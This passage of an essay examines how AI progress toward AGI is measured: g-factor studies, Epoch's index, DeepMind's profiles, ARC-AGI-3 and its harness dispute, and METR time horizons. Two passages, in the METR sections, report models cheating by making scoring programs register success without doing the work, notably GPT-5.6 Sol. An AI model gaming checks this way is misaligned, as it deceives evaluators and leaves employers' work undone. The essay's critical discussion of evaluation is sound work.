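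Averages also conceal differences in difficulty. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, note that two systems can have the same mean although one fails only at trivial tasks and the other only at the hardest. They propose plotting success against difficulty and measuring how widely a system's successes spread along that scale. A narrow spread counts as high generality, because the system succeeds at the easy tasks and fails beyond a certain difficulty. A machine that could do only the very easiest tasks would also score high, so a measure of how difficult a task the system can handle is needed as well.

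### The general factor

Psychologists have a different reason for giving a person one score. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed a single underlying factor, *g*, for general intelligence. To extract it, a researcher makes a table with a row for each person and a column for each test, rescales the columns to have the same average and spread, and calculates the correlation between every pair of tests. The researcher then finds the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person. Statisticians call this sum the first principal component, and a person's value on it is their *g* score.

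The strength of *g* is the share of all variation in the scores that this one component accounts for. If $K$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the share is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

If ten tests were unrelated, the first principal component would explain 10% of the variance in scores, which would indicate no general factor. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.5, it would explain 55%. In human test batteries, it usually explains 40% to 60%. Psychologists still disagree about whether the general factor, *g*, is a real capacity in the brain or a convenient summary of many overlapping ones.

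Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, applied the method to language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests. His table has 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 and 14 benchmarks, with more than half of the cells empty. For the 19 models with results on all five of his main benchmarks, one component accounted for 90% of the variation, far more than in people. Part of this is because later models are better at almost everything. When Krakauer removed this trend over time, the share fell to 77%.

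The rise and fall in the title refers to models of similar age. The share was 92% among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released in the following six months. It fell to 64% among four models released after September 2024, measured on a slightly different set of benchmarks. Krakauer attributes the decline to developers starting to specialise their models for extended reasoning, coding and tool use, after they had all been training larger versions of the same design.

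That explanation is plausible, but the samples are tiny. Krakauer's significance tests show that a general factor exists in both seven-model groups, but not that it was weaker in the later one, and he could not run the test on four models. He also tested for a change over time as he added models one by one, but concedes that this test can give a positive result for a steady trend even without a change in structure. The apparent weakening could also come from the benchmarks. As models approach full marks on a test, their scores differ less, and a test on which all models score about the same can't correlate strongly with other tests.

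Krakauer also reports that models trade one ability against another after *g* is removed, with seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks correlating negatively. Most of this pattern comes from the arithmetic of removing *g*. His five benchmarks contribute almost equally to *g*, so removing it is much like subtracting each model's own average, which leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero. A high remainder on one benchmark therefore means lower remainders on the others. With five benchmarks, this effect alone produces an average correlation of −0.25, and Krakauer found −0.24.

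Even a very strong *g* would not show that AGI has arrived. It measures whether abilities go together across models, not how high they are, so models that were bad at every task could still have a *g* of nearly 100%. An ability that every model lacks also has no effect on *g*. If all models score zero on long-term memory storage, those scores don't vary, so they can't correlate with scores on the other tests.

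### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes an index that also gives each model one score. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capabilities, the index combines benchmarks in coding, mathematics, agentic work, knowledge and writing, and fixes its scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. These numbers are arbitrary, as degrees Celsius are, and neither marks human level.

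A plain average would be useless here, because few models have taken the same tests. Epoch borrows from item-response theory, a method that lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form, known as the Rasch model, the chance of success depends only on the gap between the test-taker's ability $\theta$ and the task's difficulty $\beta$:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

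A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known results, so a good score on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same score on an easy one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which set out the approach, uses each benchmark's average result because results on individual questions are often unavailable. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore double its weight.

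The index does rank models consistently. *Messier* (2026), a collection of test results for AI agents, applied the Rasch model to its own data and ranked a matched set of 74 models in an order that agreed with Epoch's. We would expect such agreement if there were a strong general factor. Both rankings use each model's best result across several settings, so they describe performance under favourable conditions rather than in everyday use.

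Epoch's method assumes a single dimension, the one whose strength Krakauer set out to measure. A single score makes it easier to track progress over time, but it doesn't show where a model is weak. Long-term memory also isn't one of the index's five benchmark groups, so a model's score could rise for years even if it never gained long-term memory.

### DeepMind's profiles

Google DeepMind's framework, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, uses a profile instead of a single score. It lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two other faculties, problem solving and social cognition, combine these.

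Researchers would first give the system a range of tasks for each faculty, kept private so that developers could not train on them. They would then give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they would plot the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty, with a margin of uncertainty.

DeepMind considers a system that beats the median in all ten faculties a match for at least half of the human sample. Few individuals would meet this standard or the one for "Competent AGI". If every pair of faculties correlated at 0.5, as in the example of *g* above, and the scores followed the usual bell curve, only one person in eleven would beat the median in all ten.

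The profiles in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* are of hypothetical systems, because many of the necessary tests did not exist when it was published in March 2026. When DeepMind announced the paper, it offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties it said had the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### Do human categories fit machines?

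Both lists of ten come from research on people, and a machine's abilities may not divide along the same lines. In people, the ability to repeat a long string of digits correlates with reasoning ability, but a computer can repeat a million digits without being able to reason at all. Krakauer's data contain a hint of different groupings in language models. After he removed *g*, school arithmetic grouped with coding, and competition mathematics grouped with graduate-level science, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues put arithmetic and advanced mathematics in one domain. Krakauer's sample of nineteen models is too small to establish a new classification, but his results don't support the existing one.

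The lists also differ. Only DeepMind's gives attention and metacognition their own categories. The other list gives speed a tenth of the total, while DeepMind measures speed separately because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. Even if every test were perfect, a total would therefore depend on which list the grader used.

DeepMind concedes that some parts of human cognition may be irrelevant to machines and that machines may have abilities people lack, but replies that its framework tests what a system can do, not how it does it. A system that can't learn or plan will fail at some human work, however it is built. This is a good defence of the categories as a checklist. It is a less convincing reason to generalise from test results to untested abilities, because doing so assumes that abilities correlate in machines as they do in people. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* accordingly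 recommends also testing a system on the actual work before it is used.

### When the lowest score matters most

Two systems with the same total score can perform differently on a long task, and the total alone can't be used to predict the difference. Suppose an accounting firm needs a machine for a three-week audit and can choose between two that each score 90% overall. One scores 90% in each of ten domains. The other scores 100% in nine but has no long-term memory. The second machine is probably better on the first morning. By the third day, someone has to tell it again which invoices the client has already explained, and its perfect arithmetic doesn't make up for that.

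A single total doesn't show which abilities a model lacks, however they are weighted. If memory storage counted for a third of the total instead of a tenth, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 42%, but a reader who saw only the 42% still wouldn't know what was missing. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a total of 90% and a zero for memory storage would suffer from a form of "amnesia", and they recommend publishing the full profile along with the total. Most people who cite their work quote the total because it is short enough for a headline.

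## Testing on unfamiliar problems, and deciding what counts as the system

A profile shows how well a system does the kinds of tasks its graders chose. If its developers trained it on thousands of similar tasks, a good profile is weak evidence of how it would handle new kinds. François Chollet, a co-founder of the ARC Prize Foundation, designed a series of tests to measure how well systems handle unfamiliar problems. GPT-6 Astra nearly completed the latest of these tests in September 2026, but only with a harness that preserved its reasoning, and people disagree about whether the score should be credited to the model.

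### Skill and intelligence

In his 2019 paper "On the Measure of Intelligence", Chollet distinguishes skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires new skills. Developers can make a system skilled at almost any fixed task by building in knowledge or giving it enough practice, so skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence.

Suppose a German and a Korean take the same six-month course in Dutch and get the same mark in the exam. Their skill is equal, but the Korean learned more efficiently, because the German could guess much of the vocabulary from the start. Chollet's measure takes this head start into account. In simplified form, it averages the following quantity over a range of tasks:

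$$\text{skill reached} \times \frac{\text{generalisation difficulty}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

Prior knowledge is the relevant information a system has before it begins to learn, and experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how much the task differs from what the system has practised. If a task repeats the practice material, the difficulty is close to zero, and even a perfect performance scores almost nothing. Legg and Hutter's formula does not divide by prior knowledge and experience, so an agent with the winning moves built in would score at least as high as one that had to work them out.

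Chollet's measure, like Legg and Hutter's, depends on the lengths of computer programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly. A test can still approximate the measure if its problems require very little prior knowledge and allow very little practice.

### From grid puzzles to games without instructions

Chollet published such a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), with the paper. It is now called ARC-AGI-1. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed space with yellow. People take about 30 seconds per puzzle on average. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format, but its rules involve several steps and people need about five minutes.

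Every ARC puzzle is different and the ARC Prize Foundation keeps the scored ones private, so memorising answers doesn't help. But a developer can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions. In the paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation says it believes this happened, deliberately or not. When its staff tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning treated the number 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the correct ARC colours, but the prompt didn't mention ARC or say which number stood for which colour. This is good evidence that Gemini's training data included ARC data, though it doesn't show how much of its score came from that.

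ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small video games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, rules or goal, so the player has to try actions, see what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

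The score for a level compares the number of actions a system took, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

To set the baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game for the first time, ranked those who completed a level by how few actions they used, and took the one in the middle. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets only 25% of the credit, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The squaring penalises systems that win by trying everything. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, an agent that matched the baseline on level 1, used twice the actions on levels 2 and 3, and then got stuck would score

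$$\frac{1 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 + 3 \times 0.25}{1+2+3+4+5} = 15\%$$

although it had finished 60% of the levels. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus on a level, but no game can score more than 100%.

The foundation says that humans can solve all the games, but it accepted a game if at least two of the ten testers finished every level, so a typical person would probably fail some of them. Someone who finished every level but took one and a half times as many actions as the baseline would score 44%. An average member of the public would therefore score well below 100%.

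### From half a per cent to 99.9%

The main results on the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation uses to test commercial models, came within six months.

- March 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score at release, 0.50% in the revised table of April. The best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%.
- After the release: GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.
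- July 2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's model before Astra, scored 7.8%. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called this "incredible for being good and incredible for being bad", since it was 18 times GPT-5.5's score and still tiny.
- 24 July 2026: Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16%.
- 3 September 2026: GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness and 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness.

Willison (2026) noted in *GPT‑6 Astra* that Anthropic's competing model, Claude Fable 5, had no published score when Astra came out. Astra's lead over the best rival was therefore unknown.

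ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* adds that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This figure almost certainly comes from the Provider Adapter runs, because Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and would have scored far higher if it had used so few actions there.

The number of actions measures only one kind of efficiency. The foundation's paper lists time, computation, data and risk as resources that a test might count, but the foundation deliberately counts only actions. A model loses no points for thinking longer between moves. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 per game if Astra played each of the 55 once. The foundation paid its human testers $115 to $140 for a session of about nine games, plus $5 for each game they solved, or at most about $21 per game. Astra needed fewer moves than people to learn these games,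 but it cost more than 15 times as much per game.

### What each harness keeps between moves

On the Standard harness, a move goes like this:

1. The harness sends the model the current state of the game, along with any notes the model chose to keep.
2. The model reasons about what to do, then replies with an action and any new notes.
3. The harness carries out the action and passes the notes on, but discards the reasoning.

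The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the reasoning, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the conversation grows too long, it replaces older material with a summary, a process called compaction, so the model can build on earlier work throughout the game.

Suppose that on move 12 a model concludes that a blue block moves only when a red one touches the wall, after ruling out two other explanations. It writes down the rule but not the explanations it rejected. If the rule fails on move 30, a model on the Standard harness may test both rejected explanations again, and every wasted action lowers its score. On the Provider Adapter harness, it can still use the reasoning that ruled them out.

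OpenAI lets users choose how much effort Astra spends on reasoning, and the model's scores at different settings fit this explanation. On the Standard harness, its score rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at the maximum, while on the Provider Adapter harness it stayed between 98.4% and 99.9% over the same range. More thinking before each move seems to make up for part of what the model loses on the Standard harness, and to be hardly necessary on the Provider Adapter harness, where it loses nothing. On the Standard harness, the maximum run also cost less than the medium run ($26,098 compared with $48,090), because a model that plays better needs fewer moves.

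These settings also explain a change in Astra's reported score that looked suspicious. Live Science, citing Fortune, reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave the score as 98.6% and the published version gave 99.9%. ARC Prize's results include both scores, 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% at high effort. OpenAI apparently switched to the highest of several real scores, which makes Astra look better but makes little difference here.

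### The dispute over GPT-5.6 Sol

The disagreement about harnesses began in July, when Opus 5 scored 30% on ARC-AGI-3 and OpenAI's model scored 7.8%. OpenAI ran GPT-5.6 Sol itself with retained reasoning and compaction and reported 38.3%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI argued that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that it used the same setup for everyone to keep the comparison fair. But ARC Prize may have connected to OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had, in which case using the same setup favoured Anthropic.

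In response, Chollet ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that the provider did not develop for ARC-AGI-3 and that all its customers can use. He admitted that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. The Decoder reads this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet didn't say so directly, but that conclusion follows from his rule if the settings OpenAI used were available to all its customers.

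The foundation now publishes results from both harnesses and labels them. Live Science reports criticism that rival developers have no access to the Provider Adapter harness. This objection isn't decisive under Chollet's rule, because the rule requires that OpenAI's customers can use the same settings, and a rival can offer equivalent ones for its own models. But the lack of access does make 99.9% a poor basis for ranking Astra against a model that has only a Standard score.

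### The model, or the model with its equipment?

The scores of OpenAI's two models suggest a different division of credit between the model and the harness from the one in Constantin's (2026) headline, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

| Model | Reasoning discarded after each move | Reasoning kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

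Retaining the reasoning added 31 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. Replacing Sol with Astra added 55 points without retained reasoning and 62 with it. The comparison is rough because OpenAI produced the 38.3% itself, possibly with different settings from the Provider Adapter harness. Still, changing the model seems to have mattered more than changing the harness.

There is a good argument for testing the model with as little equipment as possible, because a harness can contain its designers' intelligence, and then the score measures the designers. To demonstrate this, the foundation released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying what human players did. It also hired researchers to build harnesses with access to only three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% alone and 97.1% with a harness from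 Duke University. On another game it scored 0% with or without that harness. The designers had supplied a strategy that suited some games and not others, which isn't general intelligence.

The foundation also takes the Duke result as proof that poor perception doesn't explain the low scores, contrary to the title of *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, which puts perception before planning. The foundation's conclusion goes too far, because the Duke harness let the model run its own code on earlier states of the game, which could have helped it to perceive as well as to plan.

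The argument against handmade strategies has less force against a general-purpose memory, which contains nothing about the test until the model puts it there. The argument also depends on being able to test a model without equipment. In March the foundation said that its official scores would involve no harness, but its software already carried each of the model's replies over to the next turn. Without some software of this kind, a language model couldn't play at all. What counts as part of the model also changes over time. In its paper, the foundation points out that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique that outsiders applied to GPT-3 and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. If OpenAI built retained reasoning into Astra's standard interface, the score without special settings would rise, although the neural network would be the same.

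People who favour counting the equipment as part of the system often compare the model to a person who takes notes. ARC Prize's human testers had no scratch pad, so a strict examiner might deny the model one too. But the testers could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier, while a model on the Standard harness can keep notes but loses the rest of its reasoning after every move. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to the conditions in which people set the baseline, although it may preserve past reasoning more exactly than any person could.

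For a claim about AGI, it is therefore reasonable to count general-purpose memory as part of the system and to exclude anything someone built using knowledge of the test. The claim then applies to Astra combined with its memory, and anyone who makes it should say so. The 62.7% score is the better guide for a researcher who wants to know what training alone has put into the neural network. Neither score shows that Astra can use what it learns from one game in its work a month later.

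### Why a perfect score would not prove AGI

The ARC Prize Foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The 55 games test only a small part of that ability. ARC Prize describes their scope as tightly bounded, with fixed rules and definite goals. In these games, the same action in the same situation always has the same result, and the player finds out immediately when a level is complete. A shop manager who cuts her prices can't be sure how customers or competitors will react, and she gets no clear signal that she has succeeded. Low scores on this test are more informative than high ones. When models scored below 1% on games that people finish in minutes, this was strong evidence that they lacked a basic human ability. Astra's result removes that evidence, but it doesn't show that no other abilities are missing.

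Astra's result also weakens the claim in the foundation's spring paper that reasoning models succeed only where they already know a lot about a subject and can get exact feedback on their answers. The games do give exact feedback, but the designers tried to make specialised knowledge useless, and Astra still learned them. However, OpenAI may have trained Astra on similar games. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising solutions but doesn't stop it from practising on imitations, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether the claim is wrong.

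On the day of the launch, Gary Marcus (2026) took a similar view in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calling the score "great and impressive" but denying that it was proof of AGI. His objection doesn't depend on the harness, and would apply equally if Astra had scored 99.9% without retained reasoning. He thinks the key question is how robust the ability is. He expects Astra to do best where a computer can check the answers and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He called the whole assessment "VERY tentative".

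ARC Prize had observed that Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state of play. Marcus, who has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbolic models of this kind, considered himself vindicated. But he complained that OpenAI had revealed little about how the system works, and that enthusiasts had been able to try it before sceptics could.

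Marcus would like to see Astra attempt the ten tasks from his bet with Miles Brundage. As far as he knew, no AI had completed any of them. In the list that gleem reproduces in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a Physics Forums discussion, the fourth task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. This is close to ARC-AGI-3, but commercial games also have dialogue, stories, three-dimensional scenes and enemies that don't wait for the player's next move. The foundation left all of these out to isolate learning from knowledge and reflexes, so success on ARC-AGI-3 is encouraging for Marcus's task but doesn't complete it.

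## Measuring how long a task a model can finish

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can learn a game that takes a person minutes. Critics of the AGI claim are more doubtful about work that takes days, and the best-known evidence on that comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a research non-profit in Berkeley, California. METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50% or 80%. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. For most purposes, the longest job someone could hand over to a model is much shorter than its 50% horizon, though many readers treat the two as the same.

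### From a stopwatch to a curve

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and explains the current version in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The current version uses 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task has written instructions and a program that checks whether the result is a success. A short task might involve looking up a fact, while a longer one might involve training a program that sorts data into categories.

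METR then times paid professionals, who have about five years of experience on average, as they do the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the model, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. It ignores failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so 30 minutes and two hours combine to one hour, rather than the 75 minutes an ordinary average would give. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, by the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), reports that METR had no valid measurement for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead.

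Next, METR puts the model in a harness and runs it six times on each task, within limits on time and tokens. Staff check whether the model cheated by getting the scoring program to report a success without doing the work, and change the scores if necessary.

Finally, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\,\log_2 t$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do a task and $p$ is the model's chance of success. The fraction on the left is the odds, so a chance of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. Fitting the formula to the results gives the values of $a$ and $b$. A higher $a$ means a more capable model, and a higher $b$ means that success falls off faster as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the Rasch model behind Epoch's index, but uses the logarithm of human time in place of an unknown difficulty.

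At the 50% horizon the odds are 1 to 1, so their logarithm is zero and $\log_2 t = a/b$. At the 80% horizon the logarithm of the odds is 1.39, so $\log_2 t = (a - 1.39)/b$. The formula doesn't include the time the model takes. When agents succeed, they are typically several times faster than people, so a model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes.

### From 30 seconds to a work week

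Most of the values in this table are in Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | about 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | about 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
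| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a work week |

The values are not strictly comparable because METR has changed its tasks over time. For example, Opus 4.5's horizon rose to 5 hours 20 minutes when METR switched to a larger set of tasks in January 2026. For Mythos Preview, METR also gives an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

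Astra's value comes from METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), which adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. The figure of about a work week comes second-hand from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which takes it from the news site The Information, along with an estimate that horizons now double every 3.6 months.

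Estimates of the doubling time vary a lot. METR's first was about seven months, for models released since 2019. When METR (2026) recalculated the horizons of 14 models in January, it got 196 days for the whole series, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. In a year, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 3.6 with a doubling time of 196 days, 10 with the November figure of 3.6 months, and 17 with 89 days. Progress seems to have sped up after 2023, but the most recent periods contain few models, so one unusually good or bad result can change the estimate considerably.

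Equal steps on this scale also don't always mean equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated the difficulty of each task from the models' results and compared it with the human time. Longer tasks were harder for the models over most of the range, but 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Most of the rise from GPT-4 to o1 falls between 2 and 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

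### From 50% to 80% and 99%

Few employers would be satisfied with an assistant whose work is wrong half the time. The 50% horizon is not much use to them until it is converted to a horizon at a higher success rate, and the result depends heavily on how failures arise.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). Suppose the chance of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute of a task, counted in human time. Success then declines with length in the same way as a radioactive material decays. If $T$ is the 50% horizon, the chance of finishing a task of length $t$ is

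$$p = 2^{-t/T}$$

A model with a five-hour horizon would finish half of all five-hour tasks, a quarter of ten-hour tasks and one in sixteen twenty-hour tasks. Solving the formula for $t$ gives the horizon at any other success rate:

$$t = T \log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

For an 80% success rate, the logarithm is 0.32, so the 80% horizon should always be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. Counting steps gives the same result. A model that gets each step right 99.3% of the time finishes a 100-step task about half the time. To finish it 80% of the time, the model has to get each step right 99.8% of the time, so its mistakes have to fall from about seven in a thousand steps to about two.

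Claude Opus 4.5 doesn't fit this model. With a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, it should have an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes, as The Decoder reports in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Claude Mythos Preview is closer but also falls short, with an 80% horizon that is at most 0.19 of its 50% horizon.

METR's logistic curve can pass through both of Opus 4.5's measured points because it has a second adjustable number, $b$. The two horizons are 3.4 doublings apart, so $b$ is 1.39 divided by 3.4, or about 0.41. This means the odds of success fall by a third each time a task doubles in length. The two statistical models then give very different horizons for Opus 4.5 at high success rates.

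| Success rate | Constant rate of failure | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 93 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 44 minutes | 7 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 7 seconds |

Opus 4.5 failed at more of the short tasks than Ord's model predicts, but the logistic curve gives it a better chance on long ones. On a 40-hour task, the curve gives it a 22% chance of success, compared with 0.3% if the rate of failure were constant, as Ord's model assumes.

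A likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for a machine. If a model nearly always succeeded at half the tasks in a collection and nearly always failed at the other half, regardless of length, its success rate would be about 50% for short and long tasks alike. Real results somewhat resemble this pattern. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. If success depended only on how long a task takes a person, and each run were independent, about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would have been all successes or all failures, but the actual share was 83%.

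Running the model again therefore helps less than the 50% figure suggests. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts at a task would produce at least one success 97% of the time. But if a third of the tasks are beyond the model, it will solve at most two-thirds of the full set, however many attempts it gets.

The mismatch is good evidence against a single constant failure rate across all the tasks. Each task could still have its own constant rate, high for some and low for others, which would also flatten the overall curve. The mismatch also depends on a 27-minute estimate that may be off. METR estimated $b$ separately for each model, but when Nguyen and Fithian tested their methods on tasks they had held back, a common $b$ for all models predicted success better on nearly every measure. With a common $b$, the 80% horizon would be the same fraction of the 50%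 horizon for every model, and the differences between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview would be partly noise.

The seven-second figure comes from extending a curve nearly eight doublings beyond the last point used to draw it. METR declines to publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on. Faulty tasks would also matter much more, because even a perfect model scores only 98% if the scoring program is broken in one short task out of fifty. The two measured horizons in the table are consistent with 99% horizons that differ by a factor of more than 30, so they don't show that Opus 4.5 was unreliable after seven seconds. Anyone who needs 99% reliability has to test for it directly.

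Reliability has nevertheless improved. The 80% horizon rose almost sevenfold from Opus 4.5 to Mythos Preview, while the 50% horizon rose at least threefold. The tasks changed between the two measurements, which may explain part of the difference.

### Why the newest values are the least certain

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs both tasks the model can do and tasks it can't. As models improve, they fail fewer of the available tasks. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had. The longest of those tasks took people about 30 hours.

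The problem was already visible with Claude Opus 4.6, whose 12-hour horizon had a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, as Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. That range runs from about level with Opus 4.5 to far ahead of every other model at the time. Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often estimated than measured. Her colleague David Rein, quoted by Lee, wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." For this reason, some users of the data leave out the highest values. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of software, follows METR's own rule and omits every model above 16 hours when it fits a trend.

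Cheating makes the newest values even harder to interpret. In June 2026 METR reported three horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model had cheated: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. The lowest value is the right one for an employer, because a run that fools the scoring program leaves the work undone. It is harder to tell what the model could do if it tried honestly, because a cheated run doesn't show whether the model could have solved the task. The highest value is nine times the length of the longest task, so it mostly reflects the shape of the curve. In October, Nguyen and Fithian still described METR's chart as ending with Mythos Preview.

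METR's new tasks should reduce the uncertainty about the longest time horizons, but they may not extend the old scale consistently. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising steadily with the time a task takes humans beyond the present range. Difficulty could level off again between one week and one month, and a small gain in ability would then make a model appear to have improved enormously.

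### Clean tasks, mostly software

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin considers METR's self-contained tasks so unrealistic that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will replace workers. He draws on METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program scores every result, which leaves little room for judgement. None of the tasks requires working with or against others, few involve a scarce resource, and few penalize a mistake. A programmer who deletes a customer's data can't start again from a fresh copy, as a model can in its next run.

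METR also rated its tasks for messiness, meaning how much they shared the awkward features of real work. Witkin points out that no model in the original paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half, and he thinks this should have been the headline result. His point about the level of ability is fair, but the models in that paper are from early 2025 or before, and a model that now succeeds at half of all 12-hour tasks might do much better on the messy ones. METR acknowledges the general problem and reports that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of leaving it to a scoring program.

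Its November update is a first attempt to include such work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one new task was to design a test for AI models, and METR's researchers found none of the results useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. These are only two kinds of task, and METR's staff may be unusually strict judges of tests. But the models failed at the part of research that a scoring program can't check, which is also where developers find it hardest to train models by rewarding correct answers.

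Horizons in other fields are often very different. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. The method hardly works in fields where the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether a model will succeed. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that this was true of questions about videos, and a later study that found the same for a broad range of paid work. A "12-hour horizon" in such a field would mean little, because the model might fail at many five-minute tasks and succeed at many that take days.

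The scale also depends on the people METR timed. They had never seen the tasks before, so METR compares them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who already knows the project would often finish much sooner. A task that METR lists at eight hours might take the regular programmer two, so a model that completes it would save the firm two hours of work.

### Sixteen minutes inside OpenAI

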